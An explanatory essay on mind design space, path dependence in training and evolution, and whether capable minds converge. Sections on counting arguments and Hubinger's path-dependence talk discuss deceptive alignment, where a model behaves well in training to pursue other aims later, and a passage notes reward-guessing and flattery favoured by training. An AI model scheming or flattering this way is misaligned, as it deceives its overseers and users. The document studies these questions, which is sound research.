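# Whether starting conditions determine which minds can be reached, and whether capable minds converge

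## Possible minds, reachable minds and convergence

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, whether or not anything could ever produce them. It includes human minds, octopus minds and the minds of AI systems that nobody has built. Every existing mind came from a process that explored a small part of this space. Natural selection produced animal brains, and a training procedure called gradient descent produces most current AI systems. Any such process has a starting point and limited time, energy and data.

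Some researchers think small early differences determine which minds a process can reach, while others think capable systems become alike wherever they start. The dispute draws on philosophy of mind, evolutionary biology and the mathematics of learning. It also matters in practice for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

### The space of possible minds

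The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the title of a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist. Sloman wanted to survey what different systems can do, and which mechanisms let them do it, instead of asking whether a thing has a mind. He expected many sharp breaks between kinds of system, and wrote that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Ball, 2022, *The Book of Minds*). In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in this space extraterrestrial intelligence, forms of evolved intelligence that are possible but have never occurred, and every way people might build AI.

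Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, made the idea more precise by treating minds as programs. He argues that if materialism is true, minds can be accurately simulated in software, so each mind corresponds to some program. Since a program is a string of zeros and ones, each mind has its own number. Minds are therefore countable, meaning they could in principle be listed in order. There are also infinitely many, because one could copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the favourite number to N + 1, and repeat this forever.

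That argument is valid, but the minds it generates differ only by a single trivial fact, so their infinite number tells us little here. Claims about what "most" possible minds are like have a related problem. No probability distribution gives equal weight to every item on an infinite list, so these claims have no definite meaning until someone specifies how to weight the minds. Yampolskiy left this open and proposed that a new field, which he called intellectology, study the distribution of minds and the attractors among them. A process that produces minds supplies a weighting, because it produces some minds often, others rarely and a great many never.

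### Possible, reachable and likely

In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996), Sloman described "trajectories in design space", the routes by which one design can turn into another. For example, frog spawn turns into a tadpole and then into a frog. Sloman suspected that no change to the environment could turn a frog's egg into a giraffe. He did not know whether some sequence of evolutionary pressures could lead from frogs to giraffes, possibly by way of a simpler ancestral form.

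People often confuse three questions: which minds are possible, which of them a given process can reach, and which it is likely to reach. The same distinctions apply to animals. Giraffes are possible, but a frog egg cannot develop into one. A lineage of frogs may be able to evolve into giraffes over many millions of years, but it is very unlikely to do so.

Let P be a process, s its starting conditions (whatever is fixed before or early in the process) and r its resources. The reachable set R(P, s, r) contains every mind that P can reach from s with r, and p(m | P, s, r) is the probability that P ends at mind m. The claim that "the start decides the outcome" can mean that R changes with s, so that some minds become unreachable, or, more weakly, that R stays the same and only the probabilities change.

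Many bad arguments in this area confuse which minds are possible, which can be reached, and which are likely. The huge range of possible minds does not show that future AI systems will be strange, because nobody picks AI systems at random from that whole range. Similarly, if a hundred training runs produce similar systems, that is evidence about what is likely from those hundred starting points, but the same process might still reach something different from a starting point that nobody tried.

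Sloman suggests that it may be physically impossible to assemble a working adult human brain directly, but still possible to grow one. Whether a mind of that sort can exist in practice depends partly on its history.

### How training produces a network

Most of the experimental evidence comes from neural networks, which are mathematical structures of simple connected units, usually in layers. Each connection has a strength called a weight. The network's architecture is how many layers it has and what connects to what. When the network is given an input, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the resulting pattern of internal activity is the network's representation of that input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers in an image model may come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

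Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice takes the difference between each output and the correct answer, squares it, and averages over the examples. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For a single weight w, loss L and step size η, the rule is:

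w ← w − η · dL/dw

A training run repeats this step many times. A number called the seed determines the run's random choices, such as the initial values of the weights. Changing only the seed produces a sibling of the original network.

The starting conditions of such a run are of several kinds:

- the initial weights, normally small random numbers;
- the architecture, which limits what the network can compute at all, however long the training lasts;
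- the data, and the order in which the training run presents them;
- the objective, meaning the loss or the reward that training pushes the system to improve;
- early goals, if the system acquires any, since a system that already has aims may respond to later training in the light of them.

Experiments usually vary only one or two starting conditions. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a collection of fifty training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, so these runs can't separate the two effects. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs in which only one of the two changes, at one model size. It finds tentative signs that data order causes somewhat more variation than initial weights, at least in which subject areas contribute to learning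 at each stage. All fifty PolyPythias models share a family of architectures, a body of text and an objective, so similarities among them are evidence about the effects of seeds but don't show what a different objective or text would have done.

### What it is that converges

Convergence means that systems that started differently become more alike. The term is nearly useless unless one specifies in what respect, and four respects matter here.

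Behaviour is what a system does with its inputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures it by comparing the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Representation is how a system's internal activity encodes its inputs. Two networks have similar representations if inputs that lie close together in one network's activity also lie close together in the other's. Architecture is the layout of a system's parts. Goals are the outcomes a system steers towards across many situations, including ones it has not met.

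Two systems can agree in one of these respects and differ in another, as a toy example shows. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no other operations, so the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), the task is to return x₁ and ignore x₂, and the network has two hidden neurons. Network A puts x₁ on its first hidden neuron and zero on its second. Network B puts x₁ on the first and x₂ on the second. Both take their output from the first neuron.

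A and B have the same architecture and give the same output for every possible input, but they represent some inputs differently. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 3), A's hidden layer produces the activity (1, 0) both times, so it doesn't distinguish between them. B's hidden layer produces (1, 0) and (1, 3), which are far apart. It is just as easy to build two networks that share a representation but behave differently. A network that keeps B's hidden layer but takes its output from the second neuron has B's representation and computes a different function.

 

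Braun and colleagues prove that networks of this kind can solve a task perfectly with almost arbitrary internal representations. They illustrate this with a network that solves a classification task perfectly and whose hidden activity, when plotted, forms an elephant. If the sum of the squared weights must also be as small as possible, the training data alone determine which inputs the network represents as similar. In the toy case that sum is 2 for A and 3 for B, so this requirement rules out B. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights has a comparable effect, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or low error on new examples does not. The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear ones gave similar results. The findings suggest that good performance alone is a weak reason to expect similar internal representations, and that further constraints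 on the system matter more.

A system can also resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Shanahan (2025) observes in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that chatbots built on language models are very human-like in their use of language but very exotic in other respects. Unlike any animal brain, such a model produces text one token at a time and could be paused between two tokens for a year without changing the eventual answer.

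Goals are the hardest of the four to observe. Two chess programs could rate moves with the same code but have opposite goals, if one played the highest-rated move and the other the lowest. A single game would reveal that difference, but more complicated systems with different goals may act the same way in every situation anyone has tested. Whether goals converge as abilities grow is a separate dispute. The best-known position is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

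### Attractors belong to processes

People who expect convergence often speak of attractors in mind design space. An attractor is a state that a given process tends toward from many starting points. The phrase can mislead because a space has attractors only under some process.

Take a network with a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1. Start gradient descent at 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. The slope there is −1.5, so the first step takes the weight to 0.65, the second to about 0.80, and further steps bring it towards 1. A start at −0.5 leads to −1 by the mirror image of the same route. There are two attractors, and the sign of the initial weight decides between them. Now add a penalty of 3w² for large weights. The total simplifies to w⁴ + w² + 1, which has only one low point, at zero, and with small enough steps every start ends there. The space of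 possible weights is the same line of numbers in both cases. What changed is the objective, and with it the number of attractors went from two to one. (The agreement has a price, since w = 0 is a poor answer to the original problem. A lighter penalty of w² would have left two low points.)

In a less artificial case, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred images over many generations without a fixed target. The other was trained by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture is a complete record of its behaviour. The bred network largely keeps separate features of the image in separate parts, while the trained one splits the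 same information into redundant, tangled pieces. Two processes can therefore produce the same behaviour with very different representations. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because the procedures differ in several ways, including whether the architecture could grow, and a result from networks that draw a single picture may not carry over to language models.

### The two views and what depends on them

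On the first view, starting conditions determine which minds a process can reach, or at least which it reaches in practice. Learning and evolution are path-dependent: the end state depends on the route taken as well as the final task. Later training or selection rarely undoes early changes.

On the second view, capable systems that face the same world under similar limits on computation, memory, energy, time and data end up with similar designs. Their initial differences fade because only a few designs work well within those limits.

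Convergence and path dependence could each be true of different features of a mind, even though they look incompatible as general claims. For example, representations might converge while goals remain path-dependent. The practical consequences for alignment depend on which features converge.

If goals depend heavily on the start, the first data and the first objective deserve great care, since a mistake in them may be hard to correct later. Researchers would also have to study each new system's goals afresh, because findings about one model's goals would be of little use for understanding the next model's. If goals converge, effort put into early choices is mostly wasted, and a developer who dislikes where the process tends to end has to change the process itself, through its objective or its constraints. Findings about one system's goals would then largely apply to its successors. If only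 representations converge, a method for reading one model's internal activity would work on later models with modest changes, but researchers would have to recheck its findings about goals for each model.

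## The case that the starting point decides which minds can be reached

The case for the starting point comes from several writers, and not all of them accept its conclusion. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The space of possible minds is enormous, and all human minds lie in a tiny part of it.
2. Almost nothing is true of every possible mind, so what an AI system does depends on its particular design.
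3. Evolution and training build minds step by step, and later parts come to depend on earlier ones.
4. Once many parts depend on an early one, changing it breaks them, so the early part stays as it is.
5. AI systems start from different materials than animals did, and different pressures shape them.
6. Early differences between minds therefore last, and they affect what those minds do.

Conclusion: a process that starts in one place can reach minds that it could not reach, or would almost never reach, from another.

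The claims about the size of the space of possible minds give this argument's conclusion the least support, although they are its most famous part.

### The map and the count

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the best-known map of mind design space in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). The map shows all possible minds as a sphere. Humans fit in a small dot inside it, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ from one another very much. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than we are but are still people in some sense. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere contains all other minds, including possible AI systems too odd to count as posthuman. The sphere lies within a larger space of optimisation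 processes, where Yudkowsky places natural selection.

Yudkowsky defines the posthuman region as the minds a transhuman could grow into. His map therefore already shows one set of minds reachable from a particular starting point, humans, with many minds outside it. But he gives no argument for where the border runs, and the map has no scale or probabilities.

The essay also considers the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. A claim about all of them has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. *Mind design space is wide*, a later page on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses a smaller figure. If a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no design choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs, a number about 301 million digits long.

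Both pages use the count to argue against asking what "AIs" will want as if AI systems were a foreign tribe with its own customs. Yudkowsky says the term "AI" groups minds only by what they are not, much as a single word for all non-ducks would.

"Chances to be false" is a loose phrase, though, because designs are not independent random draws. Anton Geraschenko objects in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal...* (2016) that no integer has two different prime factorisations, even though there are infinitely many integers. A proof from the structure of numbers covers all of them, and Geraschenko thinks there may be similar theorems about highly capable minds. The number of possible designs therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims something about all minds, but it can't show that such a proof is impossible.

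### What selection leaves open

Suppose a design involves a billion independent yes-or-no choices, and training or natural selection settles all but 20 of them. That leaves 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible designs. If there had been a trillion choices and the process had again left 20 open, the number would be the same. The size of the reachable set depends on how many choices the process leaves open, not on the size of the whole space.

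Whether different starts lead to the same minds also depends on what settles the other 999,999,980 choices. If the starting conditions settle them, two starts that differ on even one of these choices lead to two sets of a million minds with none in common. If the demands of the task settle them the same way from every start, every start leads to the same million. Knowing only how many designs are possible and how many each start can reach isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

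A small reachable set can still be varied. If one of the 20 open choices distinguishes the two chess programs described earlier, half of the remaining designs play to win and the other half play to lose.

### The dispute over counting arguments

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because there are many ways for it to happen. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope attack one about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a great variety of goals would lead a system to scheme, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. Other things being equal, training should then produce a schemer. (Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version, on which the many ways to end up scheming are a reason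 to take the possibility seriously.)

Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. A training set of 992 problems still leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit it. Nearly all of these give wrong answers on new problems. Picking one at random would therefore almost never produce a network that can add, yet trained networks do get new problems right.

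Bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data, do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, found them by rewarding networks for failing on problems outside the training set. In one of their examples, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, while nearby solutions fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50%. Gradient descent can reach such networks if someone changes the objective, but it hardly ever does under the usual one.

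Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The chance is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "At random" therefore has no single meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Belrose similarly objects to calling mind space enormously broad, because nobody has said how to measure it. Pope has argued that the minds training can produce fill a much smaller region than the map suggests.

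Defenders of counting, among them the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training selects settings of a network's weights, and many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. For example, if programs are ten bits long and the first three bits are enough to specify a simple function, the other seven can take any value, so 128 of the 1,024 programs compute it. A function that needs all ten bits has only one program, so a random draw favours the simple function by 128 to 1. A count of this kind therefore predicts that networks will often generalise well.

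This reply successfully defends counting against the addition example, but a critic in the same thread asked what counting contributes once some options are so much more probable than others. The prediction now depends on a claim about inductive bias, a learning process's preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well, and people disagree about whether that bias favours schemers.

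An exchange in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses a biological example. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces animals with legs all the time. A commenter who defends counting arguments concedes that nearly all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds.

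### Whether the count was ever meant as a probability

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), applies this criticism to Yudkowsky's map. Gyges compares the count to a creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because so few of the possible sequences work. Evolution modifies sequences that already work rather than drawing them at random, and working sequences tend to resemble one another. AI developers likewise begin with data that people wrote and with systems that already exist. On this view, developers can study the structure of the minds they can reach, and the number of other possible minds is irrelevant.

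Gyges is right about random drawing, but the argument does not show that the starting point is unimportant. If developers search outward from human data and existing systems, where they begin strongly influences where they end up. Gyges draws a hopeful conclusion from this and Yudkowsky a grim one, but such an influence is compatible with either.

Yudkowsky has said that the count was never meant to supply probabilities. Replying to Geraschenko in 2016, he wrote that it corrects people who ask what the strange new species "AI" wants, but doesn't finish the argument. If it did, it would prove far too much, including that powerful minds can have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Arbital similarly leaves room for asking what most designs are like. It adds, as encouragement, that even if most designs have an unwelcome property, an unusual one may lack it.

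The count has been useful in this limited role. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* points out that a younger Yudkowsky had argued for building a superintelligence because it would work out the meaning of life and act on it. The possibility that a capable mind could have other goals undermines that plan. A commenter there objects, also correctly, that a claim about what is possible is consistent with any probability of a bad outcome from 0 to 1.

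Gyges replies that the modest reading is a retreat. The evidence includes a 2013 post in which Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would do nothing worthwhile, and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours, however developers train it. The 2013 claim covers only the case of a random goal and doesn't imply that training picks goals at random. The 2025 claim is about trained systems, so it needs evidence about what training does, which the number of possible minds can't provide.

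### Why early choices might stick

Premises 3 and 4 are about history, and the argument depends much more on them. Yudkowsky's example is ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that makes ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. According to his 2008 essay, ATP synthase is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria and has barely changed in two billion years. This is because, he argues, once many other genes depend on a gene, a mutation in it tends to break all of them. People and petunias share this machinery because they share ancestors. Two AI designs need not share any, so they might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

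The example is weaker evidence than it looks. A part can stay the same for two billion years because changing it is fatal, or because nothing close to it works better. The outcome depends on history only in the first case, and we can't tell from the lack of change which case applies.

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt has developed the idea more carefully, calling it "generative entrenchment". *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank 2004) describes an organism's development as a network of parts and events, with an arrow from each one to whatever it affects. The more that lies downstream of a part, the more entrenched it is. In the simplest models, the chance that a change to a part will be an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts downstream. If each dependent part has a 90% chance of still working after the change, independently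 of the rest, the chance that all of them still work is about 35% with 10 dependent parts and about 0.5% with 50.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by altering a simulation by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman had simulated populations of 100 gene circuits, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, in which every correct connection counted equally towards fitness. After 1,000 generations of mutation and selection, random connections had replaced about 45% of the correct ones, and Kauffman concluded that selection could not maintain the detailed wiring of large circuits. Wimsatt and Schank made losing a connection reduce fitness more when more genes lay downstream of it. Their circuits also lost about half of the correct connections, but almost all the lost connections had few genes downstream.

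The modellers chose those costs themselves. Their result shows that even a fairly small inequality in costs is enough to preserve the entrenched connections, but it doesn't show how unequal the costs are in real organisms.

Entrenchment can also loosen when an organism's parts form separate modules, because fewer of them then depend on any one part. A gene is freer to change when it has a duplicate or when something else can do its job. Early parts are also not always the most fixed. Biologists have found that related animals often differ more in their earliest stages than in a middle stage, when the basic body plan appears. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that the early steps are entrenched within each lineage, while different lineages take different routes to very similar body plans. If so, an early difference can be hard to undo and still have little effect on the result.

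Trained networks may be less prone to entrenchment than organisms. A mutation typically changes one thing and leaves everything that depends on it unchanged. A step of gradient descent can adjust every weight at once, so it can change an early feature together with the parts that use it. But each step still follows the local slope, so training may miss a better arrangement if reaching it requires passing through a worse one.

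### Different pressures on animals and language models

Entrenchment keeps two minds apart only if they started apart. In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues that animals and language models started apart. He describes animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud in a large space of possible minds.

He traces the features of animal minds to the pressures that produced them. Animals must keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, which favours self-preservation. Natural selection rewards reproduction and status, and has given animals ready-made responses such as fear and anger. Social life makes it worth devoting a lot of brainpower to understanding other minds.

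Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Developers then train them to solve problems for reward, which in Karpathy's view inclines them to guess the task and collect the reward. Companies also choose between versions of a model by testing which one keeps more users coming back, which favours flattery. Karpathy expects language models to have more uneven abilities than animals, because failing at any one of many tasks can kill an animal but not a model.

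Animals and language models are also made of different materials and probably learn differently. Karpathy thinks the objective matters more than either difference because it determines where a process tends in the long run. If he is right, some starting conditions matter much more than others, and a brain and a computer under the same pressures might end up alike.

His comparison doesn't address whether the effects of starting conditions persist. A training objective is part of the starting conditions, but it also acts at every later step. Two systems with different objectives can therefore stay different because they remain under different pressures, even if neither retains any trace of its early history. To show that history matters, one would have to put both systems under the same pressures and see whether they stayed different. The comparison also can't separate the effects of objective,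 material and data, because it covers only two kinds of mind, which differ in all three.

Karpathy himself thinks models can move away from their starting point. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, excerpted by Willison (2025), he said that AI developers are almost "starting off at a different point" in the space of intelligences, but that they could make models somewhat more like animals over time, and he thinks they should.

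### High and low path dependence

Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives the clearest account of what it would mean for a network's history to matter. Hubinger asks whether training would produce a system that behaves well only because good behaviour in training serves some other goal. Such a system acts just like a well-intentioned one throughout training, so we can't tell the two apart by their behaviour there. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias. For example, a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another could do equally well by using colour or shape. When experimenters swap the colours, networks consistently go by colour.

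Since researchers understand these biases poorly, Hubinger described two ways they might work. Under high path dependence, separate training runs can produce very different models, depending on the route each takes. To predict the result, you need to know which internal parts must form before others can, how many changes each route requires and how much each change improves performance. Under low path dependence, similar training processes arrive at essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. You can then predict the result from the data and what counts as simple for the network.

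If path dependence is high, models from repeated runs that do equally well in training may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and interventions early in training could have lasting effects. *Distillation of "How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?"* describes one such case, in which a model picks up a rough substitute for the intended goal early in training. If path dependence is low, repeated runs should produce models that behave alike even on unfamiliar inputs, and the effects of early accidents should disappear.

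Hubinger found evidence both for and against high path dependence, where what a model learns depends heavily on the particular course of its training. Copies of the language model BERT given the same further training sometimes generalised in completely different ways, and identical setups in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. As evidence for low path dependence, networks learning arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and then settle on an exact algorithm. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible.

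The data and the architecture are starting conditions, and changing them could change where every training run ends, even when path dependence is low. Hubinger's distinction is about whether the path training takes affects the result once the data and architecture are fixed.

He also allowed for mixtures. Early behaviour might predict the final model even though similar runs all end in the same place, as would happen if every run acquired and kept the same early features. So evidence that a network keeps what it learned first doesn't by itself show that another run would have turned out differently.

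### What the case needs in order to hold

The starting point decides the outcome only if early differences survive later training or selection and affect what the resulting mind does. Either condition can hold without the other. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight w, one start led to w = 1 and the other to w = −1, and more training of the same kind will never bring the two together. Yet if each network outputs w², both output 1, so no test of that output can distinguish them.

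Suppose a later task uses w itself. One system answers 1 and the other −1. The two systems already differed in w, but this affected their behaviour only in a situation that training hadn't covered. This is why Hubinger asks whether the route changes how a model behaves outside its training data.

Finding out whether the effects of a starting point persist takes a different test, in which researchers put systems that start out different under the same pressures for a long time and see whether they stay different. Biologists can do this with microbes by rerunning evolution from stored ancestors, and AI researchers can do it by repeating training runs. Even a lasting difference would support only the weaker conclusion that the starting point changes which minds are likely. To show that a mind can't be reached at all, researchers would also have to rule out that it would appear after a longer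 run or from an unusual seed.

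## The case that capable minds converge

People who expect convergence usually grant that the space of possible minds is enormous, but they argue that few of those minds can do difficult tasks. Fewer still can do them with limited energy, memory and time, and practical ways of learning find only some of those. None of these constraints depends on where a process began, so they could bring together minds that started far apart. AI researchers have also proved that agents able to reach many kinds of goal share at least one feature, a predictive model of their surroundings.

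### Hard tasks have fewer solutions

A hall light has a switch at each end. Each switch can be up or down, which makes four situations, and the light can be on or off in each, so there are 2^4 = 16 ways it could behave. The owner wants it off when both switches are down, which leaves 8. It must be on when only the left switch is up, which leaves 4, and on when only the right switch is up, which leaves 2. It must be off when both are up, which leaves 1.

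The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more likely any two of them are to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle. They count task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. Many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, so two networks that manage it may have little in common. Far fewer can sort photographs of real objects into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins think this explains why networks trained on photographs resemble the visual system of monkeys, even though engineers built them only to win image-labelling contests. They accept that some features of a brain may be accidents of history, to which the principle doesn't apply.

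Fewer solutions aren't necessarily more alike, however. As *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) points out, a few very different solutions can be more diverse than many nearly identical ones. On Cao and Yamins's definition, the solutions to the harder task are a subset of the solutions to the easier one, so the biggest difference between any two can't grow, but the average difference can. Suppose ten designs solve an easy task, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. If a harder task rules out eight of the nine, the two designs left are very different from each other.

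Two systems can also behave identically but work differently inside. Suppose an electrician builds the hall light's control from NAND gates, components whose output is off only when both inputs are on. One circuit uses five gates: two reverse the signals from the switches, two more each combine one switch's signal with the reverse of the other's, and the last combines the results. Another circuit needs only four gates. It feeds both switches into one gate and uses that gate's output twice. The light behaves the same either way, but only the five-gate circuit contains a signal that is on exactly when the left switch is down. If the electrician has only four gates, the second circuit is the only one of the two that can be built.

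Economy plays a similar part in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), which develops a mathematical version of the principle for neural networks. The paper measures a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of units in that layer that a network must use to reach a given loss. Suppose two networks solve the task, and in each of two neighbouring layers a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activity into the other's. If the earlier layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must then match individual units in the other network, apart from scale. For example, if the task requires 60 of the layer's 80 units, at least three quarters of the 80 must match.

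Another theorem covers minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units in any layer. If two such networks agree at the last layer, the agreement spreads back through the earlier layers one at a time. Exceptions exist, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

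The two researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether real systems meet these conditions. Nobody has shown that trained networks or brains are close to minimal, or that learning avoids the exceptional weights. The emphasis on economy does fit what Braun and colleagues found in simpler networks, where good performance barely constrained the internal representation unless the weights also had to be small.

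Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can keep track of time, can solve the same task in different ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same loss. But a relatively independent group of units for the slowest rhythm appeared in most training runs.

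Even when ordinary training runs reach the same solution, the cause may be the training process rather than the task. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that the earlier networks' activity could predict. The new networks still did the tasks but kept track of information in a different way, and some did better on difficult tests unlike their training. Ordinary training had not found these solutions, so at least on these fairly simple tasks, the agreement came more from its inductive bias than from a shortage of solutions.

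Harder tasks may leave fewer ways to compute a solution. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made recurrent networks trained from different random seeds more alike in their activity over time but more different in their weights. If that holds generally, harder tasks make networks' computations converge, but not their wiring.

### Shared limits on energy and hardware

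Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience and runs a market for renting AI chips, argues that brains and AI systems are under similar pressure to be efficient. Natural selection favours brains that use little energy, and competition between companies favours AI systems that are cheap to train and run. Both are also subject to the same physical limits. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and Cannell puts the practical minimum for reliable switching at around 10^−18 joules. On Earth, cooling the computer doesn't get around the limit, because the refrigerator uses up the energy saved.

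Cannell thinks the brain is close to the limits set by physics. It runs about a million times slower than a digital computer, but he argues that a slow design makes the best use of a very large memory on about 20 watts. Chip makers are now approaching the same limits. He expects them to need neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's layout, to close the remaining gap.

He makes a related argument about learning. For any sufficiently flexible and efficient learning system, Cannell proposes that ability depends mostly on the total computation that goes into its training, P = C × T, where C is the computing rate and T is the training time. His estimates, which he gives to within about a factor of ten, include:

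| System | Lifetime or training computation (operations) |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

The order roughly matches how capable most people think these systems are. Cannell adds that nearly all vertebrates share one general brain plan, and that the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain made larger. In his view, human intelligence needed no rare invention, so engineers who scale up ordinary learning should arrive at something similar.

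The formula doesn't show that their architectures will be similar, though. If any flexible and efficient architecture gains ability at about the same rate, then many architectures would work, and there is little pressure towards any one of them. Cannell also says he correctly predicted that language models would think like humans, including having many human biases. A commenter replied that a system trained to predict human text will copy human errors whether or not it shares the thinking behind them.

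The most common objection to the energy argument is that a machine doesn't have to run on as little power as a brain. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence could build itself a brain the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt power station produces as much power as about 50 million human brains use. Cannell answers that efficiency still matters, because the cost of training limits how quickly an AI system can improve itself.

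That is a reasonable answer in his dispute about how fast AI systems could overtake humans, but it does little to support the case for convergence. An electrician with a crate of spare gates has no reason to avoid the five-gate circuit, and an AI company with a power station has less reason than evolution did to avoid a design that uses a lot of power.

Shared physics can also favour different designs when different limits are tight. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on food, while a data centre has to earn back the price of its chips. The two designs in Cannell's comparison obey the same physical laws, yet differ a millionfold in speed. Resource limits are a good reason to expect convergence only where the same limit is tight for both systems.

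### A thin region inside mind design space

Quentin Pope argued in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky that most of mind design space is irrelevant because powerful minds occupy only a thin region of it. His argument relies on intrinsic dimension, which is how many independent numbers it takes to pick out one member of a set. A garden hose lying in a heap takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is one (ignoring its thickness), because the distance from the tap is enough to identify any point along it.

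Mathematicians call smooth sets of this kind manifolds. Pope says real data with many dimensions almost always lie on or near thin manifolds, with vast empty spaces between the strands. He thinks the same is true of the powerful minds that arise in universes like ours and of the ones people could build soon.

One of Pope's reasons is that brains and language models learn in similar ways. Both rely mostly on self-supervised prediction, in which the right answers come from the data itself, such as the actual next word in a text. Both add a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. According to Pope, AI researchers found this combination by looking for whatever worked on language, not by trying to copy the brain. The discovery was only partly independent, though, because artificial neural networks descend from simplified models of real neurons.

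Pope also argues that data matter more than architecture. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, was designed for text, but it handles images, sound and video games with hardly any changes. Most of the difference between a language model and an image model therefore comes from their training data. Developers of powerful near-future systems can choose from only a narrow range of data, mainly human writing from the web. Pope expects this to make AI systems more like humans than Yudkowsky's map suggests.

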